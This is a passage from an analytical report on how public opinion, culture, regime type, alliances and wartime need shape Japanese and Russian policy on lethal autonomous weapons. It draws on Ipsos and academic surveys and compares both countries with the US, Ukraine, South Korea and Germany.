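If engineers in a free country did not protest publicly, widespread objection among them would be very unlikely. Under censorship, engineers are likely to stay silent whether a few of them object or most do, so their silence is weak evidence of how many object. Statements of support are also weak evidence, because people may make them to protect their jobs.

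Silence is more informative where people speak freely about related matters. Russian war bloggers complain openly about drones that crash and commanders who waste skilled operators. If autonomous drones often attacked Russian troops by mistake, some bloggers would probably mention it, unless the drones were too rare or too secret for them to know about. Their silence about harm to Ukrainian civilians is much less informative, because the law makes that subject dangerous to discuss and many of their readers may not care.

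### What objectors could withhold

In both countries, people who disagreed with their government had the most effect when they controlled something it needed. Most Japanese universities refused to apply for grants for several years, so the ministry had to promote the programme and offer terms that scientists liked better. This is the clearest case of open opposition changing what the ministry did, although it affected research funding and not any rule about weapons. Russian volunteers had drones and people who could fly them, and the army took on both.

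Komeito's votes gave it similar power while it was in the coalition, but on autonomous weapons it asked only for wording that the government could easily accept. Legislators can still make ministers repeat or explain the pledge, which has some value because the pledge is so unclear. So far nobody has used the Diet to settle whether it forbids a drone that attacks without approval inside an area its commander has set.

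Japanese campaigners for a treaty have been free to make their case but have not persuaded the government. Russians who share their view have no legal opposition party with power, and no independent academy or court, to take up their cause. Engineers who object can still leave the country, as many did in 2022. Their departure may have slowed Russian military AI, as Zysk's account suggests, without changing the policy.

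## Surveys of public opinion

In an online survey in late 2020, 59% of Japanese people and 58% of Russians opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war. No later survey seems to have used the same question in both countries, so the best direct comparison is six years old. It predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the V2U and Japan's current drone purchases.

### The Ipsos surveys

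The market research company Ipsos surveyed both countries in January 2017, late 2018 and late 2020. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the second and third surveys. Campaigners have a legal as well as a political reason to want such polls. Millar and Moon (2015) point out in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the Martens clause makes room for the public's view of what is permissible in war, especially with new technology. They also criticise the design of many surveys on the subject.

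Ipsos told people that the UN was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that, unlike the drones in use at the time, could select and attack targets without human intervention. It then asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war.

The 2018 figures below come from Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of...* (2019). For 2020, Human Rights Watch (2021) reports the shares opposed, and Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) gives the undecided share for Japan. Ipsos also names the three countries with the largest undecided shares. The third had 26%, so Russia's undecided share was at most 26%, which limits the range of the other Russian figures.

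| Survey | Country | Sample | For | Against | Undecided | Against, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2018 | Japan | 1,102 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 77% |
| Late 2018 | Russia | 500 | 18% | 59% | 23% | 77% |
| Late 2020 | Japan | About 1,000 | 12% | 59% | 29% | 83% |
| Late 2020 | Russia | About 500 | At least 16% | 58% | At most 26% | At most 78% |

In 2018, opposition to autonomy in weapons appeared to be eleven points higher in Russia than in Japan. The gap came entirely from undecided respondents, since Russia and Japan were level among people who gave an opinion. Japan had the largest undecided share of the 26 countries surveyed, followed by Australia with 26%. If Japan's undecided respondents had all had to choose, opposition there could have been anywhere from 48% to 86%.

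Japanese opposition then rose by 11 points in two years, one of the largest increases in Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong*. Some of the rise may have come from Ipsos raising the upper age limit in Japan from 64 to 74, since older people tend to be more opposed. About a fifth of Japanese people aged 16 to 74 are over 64. If 70% of that group opposed the weapons and younger people had not changed their minds since 2018, total opposition would have been about 52%, so the new age limit would explain about four of the 11 points.

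Russian opposition was higher in the 2017 survey. Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons* lists Russia as the least supportive country that year, with 69% against. Human Rights Watch (2019) called the ten-point fall by late 2018 substantial, but noted that Ipsos had slightly revised the question. Ipsos put the uncertainty of each 2018 figure for Russia, based on a sample of 500 people, at 6.5 points either way, so part of the fall may also be due to chance.

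Opponents of autonomous weapons gave similar reasons in both countries. In 2018, 70% of opponents in Russia and 65% in Japan said that machines should not be allowed to kill, and about a third in each country worried about technical failures. Better software might win over people who worry only about failures, but it would not address the moral objection, which was about twice as common.

The cultural explanation predicts stronger opposition among older Japanese people. But across the 28 countries in the 2020 survey, average opposition rose from 54% among people under 35 to 69% among those aged 50 to 74. An age gap in Japan would therefore support the cultural explanation only if it were clearly larger than the gap elsewhere.

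Ipsos polled people on autonomous weapons again in September and October 2024, this time for Lex International, a fund that supports international law on dangerous technologies. It interviewed about 1,000 people in Japan and none in Russia, according to its *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024).

### Samples and wording

Ipsos considers its Japanese sample representative of adults under 75. Its Russian sample is more urban, educated or affluent than the population as a whole. That matters more now than in 2020, because many of the volunteers fighting in Ukraine come from poorer regions. Their families have the most to gain if machines take over dangerous jobs, and an online panel is likely to miss many of these families.

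The wording may have increased opposition. Ipsos mentioned legal and moral issues before asking for an opinion, but did not mention soldiers' lives or the possibility of an enemy having the same weapons. The exact level of opposition is therefore doubtful in both countries. The comparison between them is less affected, since Japanese and Russian respondents answered the same question, though in translation.

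An American poll shows how much wording can matter. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), conducted for an advocacy group that wants more AI regulation, asked 2,200 adults two related questions in March 2026. Only 11% disagreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment", yet 29% thought that AI weapons should "ever" be allowed to decide on their own to take a life. Some people evidently support human judgment in general but would allow exceptions. Ipsos did not ask a question that would separate these people from firm opponents.

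### Japanese studies of AI ethics

Hiromi Yokoyama's group at the University of Tokyo has used short scenarios to study Japanese attitudes in more detail. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, summarises the group's 2022 online survey in Japan, which covered eight ethical themes, including accountability, safety and human control. Anxiety was notably high in the scenario that combined AI with weapons. Answers varied with age, while the effects of gender and of understanding AI depended on the theme and scenario.

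Tilman Hartwig, Yokoyama and colleagues gave people in Japan and the United States four scenarios, one of them about autonomous weapons, with 13 questions on ethical, legal and social concerns. Country and age predicted the answers better than other personal characteristics did. In a related study, Yuko Ikkatai, Yokoyama and colleagues added Germany. The three countries differed most over the weapon scenario, and Japanese respondents were the most concerned.

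The best survey evidence that Japanese people feel unusually strongly about autonomous weapons conflicts with the Ipsos results. In 2018, 48% of Japanese people opposed the weapons, compared with 72% of Germans and 52% of Americans. When undecided respondents are excluded, opposition in Japan (77%) is higher than in the United States (68%) but still lower than in Germany (84%).

Both results can be right, because people can be concerned about a weapon without opposing its use. A Japanese voter may find autonomous weapons frightening and still be unsure whether Japan can do without them if China has them. That would produce high concern and many undecided answers, which is what the surveys found. Such opinion could move quickly in either direction after a crisis, so it is a weaker basis for government restraint than a settled taboo.

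### Russian polls on robots and drones

Russian pollsters have asked about robots and AI, mostly in civilian life. In an August 2021 survey of 2,007 adults by HSE, a Moscow university, 85% wanted people, not AI systems, to make final decisions, but the examples were of matters such as tax and public services. The state pollster VCIOM found in 2025 that 33% feared robots getting out of control and 24% worried about machines making unpredictable decisions. Russians most wanted robots in industry, disaster relief, agriculture, space and medicine, according to www1.ru (2025). Neither survey shows what Russians think about drones that pick their own targets.

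The closest Russian study is an experiment about responsibility, *Lay Attribution of Agency and Responsibility to AI and Remotely Piloted Drones* (Zernova and Rodionova, 2025). It analysed answers from 1,103 people who took an online survey in March 2023. Each participant read eight short descriptions, drawn at random from 48, in which a human, a remotely piloted drone or a drone with AI carried out a mission such as an air attack, reconnaissance or a strike by a loitering munition. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how freely the human or drone had decided and how responsible it was.

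On average, humans scored about six points higher for responsibility than remotely piloted drones and 5.7 points higher than drones with AI. Adding AI therefore raised a drone's responsibility score by only 0.3 points, but it raised the score for how freely the drone seemed to decide by 0.9 points.

Participants thus saw a drone with AI as somewhat more independent but hardly more to blame. Russian diplomats also say that responsibility stays with people. But the researchers did not ask who should answer for a drone's mistake, so the participants may have blamed the commander, the manufacturer or nobody. The researchers also did not ask whether Russia should use such drones. The participants were young, with an average age of 31.5 and nobody over 54, and had volunteered for a small payment.

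### Experiments on soldiers' lives and national security

No published survey experiment in Japan or Russia seems to have measured how support for autonomous weapons changes with human control, military advantage or the number of soldiers saved. The closest experiments were done in the United States, where Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans were more willing to use such weapons to protect US troops, and to develop them if other countries were doing so.

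*Adopting AI* (2023) used American surveys from 2018 and 2020 to measure how a threat to the country affects support for autonomous weapons. Average support was 2.03, which was low compared with civilian and other military uses of AI, but it rose to 2.31 when the question described a situation of high importance for national security. *Algorithmic Aversion?* describes an experiment on three other possible influences: the risk of accidents, doubts about who would be responsible, and the feeling that being killed by a machine is undignified.

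A Japanese version of the experiment could describe the coastal drone from the earlier example and vary whether an operator approves each attack, whether the drone works better without approval, and how many Japanese soldiers would be at risk without the drone. People with a fixed objection to killing by machine should still object when the drone works better without approval or when more soldiers would be at risk. The same experiment in Russia would show whether families' fear of losing soldiers leads to support for autonomy or just for drones of any kind.

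The most detailed recent survey also leaves out Japan and Russia. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026 across nine countries, including China, Taiwan, Germany and the United States. They asked how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to a system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. People in all nine countries rated the last use least appropriate. Because Chinese and American respondents share the Japanese dislike of autonomous weapons, it is hard to attribute that dislike to Japan's own history.

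Across the six uses combined, the belief that AI benefits society best predicted support, followed by a favourable view of military force. A moral objection to lethal autonomy mattered mainly for the fully autonomous system. Surprisingly, people who saw more risks in AI were more supportive of military AI, perhaps because they thought their country needed it. If the same pattern holds in Japan, voters could object to a drone that kills without approval and still support nearly all of the defence ministry's other plans for AI.

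### Fear and the list experiment

Russians answered the Ipsos surveys before the wartime censorship law of March 2022. A pollster who repeated the question today would have to allow for people who hide their opinions. One way is a list experiment, which estimates how many people hold an opinion without asking anyone to admit to it.

Suppose researchers randomly divide 1,000 Russians into two equal groups. The first group reads four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and each person reports only how many are true. The second group does the same with a fifth statement added: "I oppose letting army drones choose their own targets." If the first group averages 1.9 true statements and the second 2.5, the difference of 0.6 must come from the added statement, so about 60% of people oppose such drones. If only 45% said so when asked directly, about 15% were probably hiding their opposition.

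The method makes estimates much less precise. If individual counts typically differ from the average by about one, the estimate of 60% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Reducing that to four points would take around 9,600 people. Anyone who says all five statements are true also reveals their answer to the sensitive one, so researchers need a set of harmless statements that few people would agree with in full. The method also misses people who are too frightened to take part.

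In April 2022 Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub used a list experiment to measure Russian support for the war in Ukraine. When asked directly, 68% of their online sample said they supported it, but the list experiment put support at about 53%.

Fear might distort answers about autonomous weapons less than answers about the war. Russian officials themselves say that humans stay in charge, so a person can object to machines that decide to kill without contradicting the government. Russians also still express restraint about nuclear weapons. Russia Matters' *More Russians Oppose Use of Nukes Against Ukraine* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, in which 60% said that using them in Ukraine could not be justified and 29% said that it could, down from 39% in November 2024. But Russia has not used nuclear weapons in the war, so people who oppose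 their use are not criticising anything the army has done. A question about drones that have already killed Ukrainian civilians would be riskier to answer honestly.

### Similar publics, different governments

The available evidence suggests that the Japanese and Russian publics differed much less on autonomous weapons than their governments do. In 2020, the shares of people opposed in the two countries were within one percentage point of each other, while the two governments have usually voted on opposite sides at the UN. This similarity may not have lasted, because the war in Ukraine could have made Russians more willing to accept any weapon that spares their soldiers.

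The survey results count against a simple version of the cultural explanation, in which an unusually antimilitarist Japanese public keeps its government from building autonomous weapons. Japan's 59% opposition was slightly below the average for the 28 countries, and its many undecided answers do not suggest firm opposition. The main evidence for the cultural explanation comes from the scenario studies by Yokoyama's group. Culture could still influence policy through officials, since the great-power identity that Nadibaidze describes comes from diplomats' statements and not from polls.

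Regime type explains Russia's position better. The Russian government has opposed new rules even though most of the Russians Ipsos asked disliked the weapons, and it faces few consequences for ignoring them. Japanese ministers have more reason to care about public opinion. An uneasy but undecided public gives them a reason to keep repeating their pledge without forcing them to make it stricter. Ipsos also asked about a broader group of weapons than the ministry clearly rules out. Japanese policy could therefore allow a weapon that most Japanese people oppose, such as a drone that attacks without approval inside an area its commander has set.

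## Checks against other countries

The United States has the world's strongest armed forces and opposes a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, so a country need not be weak to oppose one. Germany, like Japan, has a postwar tradition of antimilitarism and an alliance with the United States, but it has backed negotiations that Japan has not asked for. Ukraine and South Korea are both short of young men, and comparing them helps to separate the effects of war from those of a low birth rate.

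In Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), 39 parties to the CCW and three observers declared that they were ready to negotiate. Germany joined, but the United States, Russia, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine did not. Not joining is weaker evidence of opposition than voting against, since a government may dislike one sentence or need to look neutral, like the Netherlands, which held the chair.

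### American opposition without weakness

Like Russia, the United States considers existing law sufficient, as Reuters (2026) reported in March. At home it regulates autonomous weapons without banning them. In a 2012 directive, revised in 2023, the Pentagon required such weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it left open what "appropriate" means, as the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* points out. Its best-known programme, Replicator, began in August 2023 and aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years.

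Nearly every country trails some rival in something, so weakness in a single respect cannot explain why some countries oppose a treaty and others support one. The United States therefore doesn't fit the weakness explanation just because the Pentagon wanted Replicator to offset China's advantage in numbers. Weakness could still add to Russia's opposition, even though Washington opposes a treaty for other reasons.

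In 2023 the American argument was mainly about timing. The United States wanted states to agree on guidelines before developing a treaty, and a spokesman urged treaty supporters to back the American and allied proposal "as an intermediate step" (Breaking Defense, 2023). By September 2026 the expert group had agreed on a working definition and a text about human judgment. American delegates praised both at a preparatory meeting that month, then asked for more work on how existing law applies, with expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges of national practice (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, automatic transcript).

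The United States still did not want to negotiate a treaty, even though states had largely taken the step that was supposed to come first. This looks more like a wish to keep its freedom of action than a concern about the order of the steps. But the delegates did name real gaps, such as uncertainty about when a modified weapon needs a new legal review, and a new administration had taken office since 2023.

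### Ukraine, where war and a shortage of soldiers coincide

Ukraine lowered its age of mobilisation from 27 to 25 in 2024 because it needed more soldiers. The government had created Brave1 in 2023, a programme that funds and tests new weapons, including drones with machine vision. Ukrainian officials generally say that people decide on attacks. But in October 2023 the company that developed the Saker Scout drone told *New Scientist* that the drone had carried out some attacks without human oversight.

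Ukraine and Russia have different types of government, different partners and opposite roles in the war, yet both put software that follows or finds targets on cheap drones after 2022. This supports the explanation based on wartime need. But the two countries also share a Soviet military heritage and had very few births around 2000, so the similarity alone does not show that the war was the cause. The timing is further evidence for the war, because both armies could foresee the shortage of men in their twenties long before 2022, but the drones spread only after the fighting and jamming had begun.

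Ukraine's diplomatic position is harder to establish. In October 2025, Ukraine (2025) aligned itself with a European Union statement on conventional weapons and repeated its support for the CCW. This does not show whether it wanted negotiations, since only 14 of the EU's 27 members had joined Brazil's statement a month earlier. Automated Decision Research counted 76 states in favour of negotiating from the experts' text by September 2026, but it is not clear that Ukraine was one of them.

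If Ukraine did back negotiations, then war, a shortage of soldiers and a drone industry together are not enough to make a government refuse to negotiate, and Russia's refusal needs some further cause. Ukraine would have had reason to back negotiations because a rule would restrict Russia too. It could also have supported them at little risk, knowing that Russia would block them. If Ukraine held back, it is more plausible that wartime need explains Russia's diplomacy as well as its drones, although Ukrainian diplomats also had reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

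### South Korea, ageing and robots

If labour shortages led directly to autonomous weapons, South Korea should be the clearest example. Its fertility rate was 0.72 children per woman in 2023, compared with about 1.2 in Japan. Although South Korea conscripts young men, its armed forces shrank by about a fifth between 2019 and 2025, to around 450,000. Under its main modernisation plan, Defence Innovation 4.0, the defence ministry aims to have crewed and uncrewed equipment fight together.

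The best evidence that ageing leads to automation comes from factories. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, argue that an ageing country runs short of the middle-aged workers who do much of its manual production, so companies install robots. They compared about 60 countries between 1993 and 2014, and measured ageing by the ratio of older workers to those between 21 and 55. A rise of ten percentage points in the ratio went with about 0.9 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of about three over the period. Ageing alone accounted for roughly 35% of the differences between countries in robot adoption.

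To check that robots or economic growth were not driving the ageing, they predicted ageing from birth rates decades earlier and found a similar relationship. They also found more robotics-related activity in American local labour markets that were ageing faster.

There are good reasons to doubt that the result applies to weapons. A factory owner keeps the money that a robot saves, but an army saves much less by replacing a conscript. Armies also recruit mainly people in their late teens and twenties, not the middle-aged workers in the study. Welding robots repeat the same movement without interference, while autonomous weapons must work against an enemy who will disguise targets and jam signals. Acemoglu and Restrepo's work supports the expectation that ageing countries will buy more machines, but it is not evidence about who should approve an attack.

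South Korea's factories fit that expectation. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 1,000 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers there in 2023, more than twice the figure for Japan or Germany. Its weapons fit less well. South Korea bought the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that searches for radars and attacks them by itself, around 2000, long before its armed forces began to run out of recruits. North Korea's air defences better explain that purchase. South Korea has also tried a sentry gun, the SGR-A1, on its land border. The gun can detect and track people, though officials have said that a soldier must approve firing.

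A country can develop autonomous weapons without having a low birth rate. Israeli women have nearly three children each, the highest rate of any rich country, and Israel developed the Harpy, which finds and attacks radars on its own.

South Korea also helps test whether antimilitarism explains Japan's position. Its constitution renounces aggressive war but has no equivalent of Article 9's ban on maintaining armed forces. In 2018 it joined the United States, Russia and Israel in telling a CCW meeting that it would not support treaty negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Global poll shows 61% oppose Killer Robots*. By September 2026 its position was close to Japan's. In the United Nations transcript, its delegate also wants the talks to stay in the CCW with the major powers involved, and does not call for negotiations.

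A government can therefore take Japan's diplomatic position without sharing its antimilitarism. Japan and South Korea both have an American alliance, dangerous neighbours and a large robotics industry, any of which could explain the position. Public opinion is an unlikely explanation, because Ipsos found in 2018 that 74% of South Koreans opposed autonomous weapons, far more than in Japan, when their democratically elected government was refusing to negotiate.

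### Germany, Japan's closest match

Berger compared Japan with Germany, whose governments have made stronger promises than Japan's. In their 2021 coalition agreement, the governing parties rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are completely outside human control and pledged to work for an international ban on them. The army has since become interested in cheap attack drones, and in 2025 it began testing loitering munitions from two German companies, Helsing and Stark. Helsing says its HX-2 drone can find a target again after losing its radio link, but that a person makes the critical decisions.

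Germany joined Brazil's statement and submitted a working paper on the "human element" with ten other European countries (listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). Its support for a treaty was less explicit a year later, at the preparatory meeting in September 2026. The German delegate looked forward to work on a "meaningful instrument" but, unlike the Austrian and Mexican delegates, did not ask for a mandate to negotiate.

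Germany, like Japan, has an antimilitarist culture and an American alliance, but it joined a statement backing negotiations in 2025, so those two factors together cannot explain why Japan stayed out. The two countries' neighbours are a likelier reason. Six of Germany's nine neighbours joined the statement, while China, Russia and the two Koreas, Japan's nearest neighbours, did not. A government gives up less by accepting a limit when most of the countries around it would accept it too. But Germany joined even though it fears Russia, which was never likely to obey such a limit. Finland and Norway, which border Russia, also joined, though Poland and the three Baltic states, which border it too, did not.

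German voters do not seem to reason unusually about these weapons either. In the experiment that Peace Research Center Prague describes, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support similarly in Germany, the United States, Brazil and China. The experiment did not include Japan.

### What supporters of a treaty have in common

The list of countries that joined Brazil's statement provides a rough test of the alliance explanation. About half of the United States' NATO allies joined (16 of 31), compared with about a quarter of the other parties to the CCW (23 of 97). An American alliance evidently does not prevent a government from supporting negotiations. The comparison probably overstates the allies' relative support, because European governments coordinate their diplomacy and many African states declared their support only in 2026.

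The alliance could still matter more in Asia, where Japan, South Korea and Australia all stayed out. The Philippines is an exception. It has had a defence treaty with the United States since 1951 and disputes reefs and waters with China, but in September 2026 it asked for a negotiating mandate and argued that the subject should not be left mainly to the great military powers. It has a much smaller defence industry to protect than Japan does.

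Turkey, a NATO member that exports armed drones, took the opposite view. According to another United Nations transcript, the Turkish delegate said for the record on the day the experts adopted their report that their work should not become even a step towards a binding instrument. She added that nothing in the text should restrict industrial activity or require states to share source code or training data. In the 2018 Ipsos survey, 78% of respondents in Turkey opposed autonomous weapons, the highest share among the 26 countries.

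France joined Brazil's statement although it has nuclear weapons and is one of the world's largest arms exporters, so an arms industry alone does not determine a country's position. Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons but has weaker conventional forces than India, joined too. It is the best example of a weaker state that wants to bind its rival. India asked for more deliberation and warned against stigmatising the technology. Weakness can therefore lead a state to support a treaty, although it has not done so in Russia.

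Few researchers have studied these patterns across many countries. In an article in *Contemporary Security Policy*, Ondřej Rosendorf looked for predictors of support for a ban. In a passage that appears on Altmetric, a site that tracks mentions of research, he concluded that it would be "exceedingly difficult" to bring in Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States if campaigners kept insisting on a prohibition. The four countries differ in type of government, birth rate and alliances, but all have advanced weapons programmes and enemies or rivals they take seriously.

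*Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) instead uses confidential interviews with officials from every UN regional group. The interviews showed that governments weigh many considerations they seldom express in the talks, so the debate can seem simpler than it is, as if governments were just for or against negotiating a treaty. Any table that sorts countries by their public positions oversimplifies in the same way.

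### The countries side by side

The figures for children per woman are for 2023 and are rounded.

| Country | Culture | Children per woman | Weakness | Alliance | Regime | War in 2026 | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Antimilitarist since 1945 | 1.2 | Weaker than China | United States | Democracy | No | Rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons; wants "effective rules" |
| Russia | Great-power identity | 1.4 | Weaker than NATO | No protector | Authoritarian | Yes | Each state chooses its controls; opposes binding rules |
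| United States | No antimilitarist tradition | 1.6 | None overall | Leads NATO | Democracy | Against Iran | "Appropriate" human judgment; opposes binding rules |
| Ukraine | Soviet military heritage | About 1 | Weaker than Russia | No treaty, but Western aid | Democracy under martial law | Yes | Officials promise human decisions; position on negotiations in 2026 unclear |
| South Korea | No equivalent of Article 9 | 0.7 | No nuclear weapons, unlike North Korea | United States | Democracy | No | Wants talks that include the major powers; no call for negotiations |
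| Germany | Antimilitarist since 1945 | 1.4 | Weaker than Russia without its allies | United States, through NATO | Democracy | No | Rejects weapons outside human control; backed negotiations in 2025 |

Population is the weakest explanation for the differences among these countries. All six have fertility rates below replacement level, and the country with the lowest rate has not gone furthest in letting drones choose targets. Regime type also doesn't predict a country's position on a treaty. The United States and Turkey oppose one, while Kazakhstan, an authoritarian ally of Russia, joined Brazil's statement.

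Comparison with other countries weakens the argument that antimilitarism explains Japan's position, but does not rule it out. Germany and Japan both publicly reject lethal weapons beyond human control, which supports the argument, but Britain and France have taken similar positions without a history of antimilitarism. The American alliance still explains Japan's wording well, though it is a poor explanation of treaty positions in general.

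Wartime need explains battlefield autonomy well, because the two countries with the heaviest jamming both moved quickly towards it. For diplomacy, the explanation that best fits the other countries is that governments with weapons to protect want to avoid being bound by rules they doubt their rivals would obey. France shows that this motive does not always determine a government's position.

These results depend a good deal on which countries are compared. If Poland replaced Germany, none of the six would have joined Brazil's statement, and the argument against explaining Japan's position by antimilitarism and the alliance together would disappear. If the Philippines replaced South Korea, dangerous neighbours and an American alliance would no longer seem to go with reluctance to negotiate.

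Choosing countries with advanced armed forces also makes opposition look more common than it is. Automated Decision Research has recorded general support for a binding instrument from 130 countries, about two-thirds of the world's total. Among the 26 countries that spoke most often at the March 2026 experts' session, which included Russia, the United States, South Korea and Japan, only half had expressed such support.
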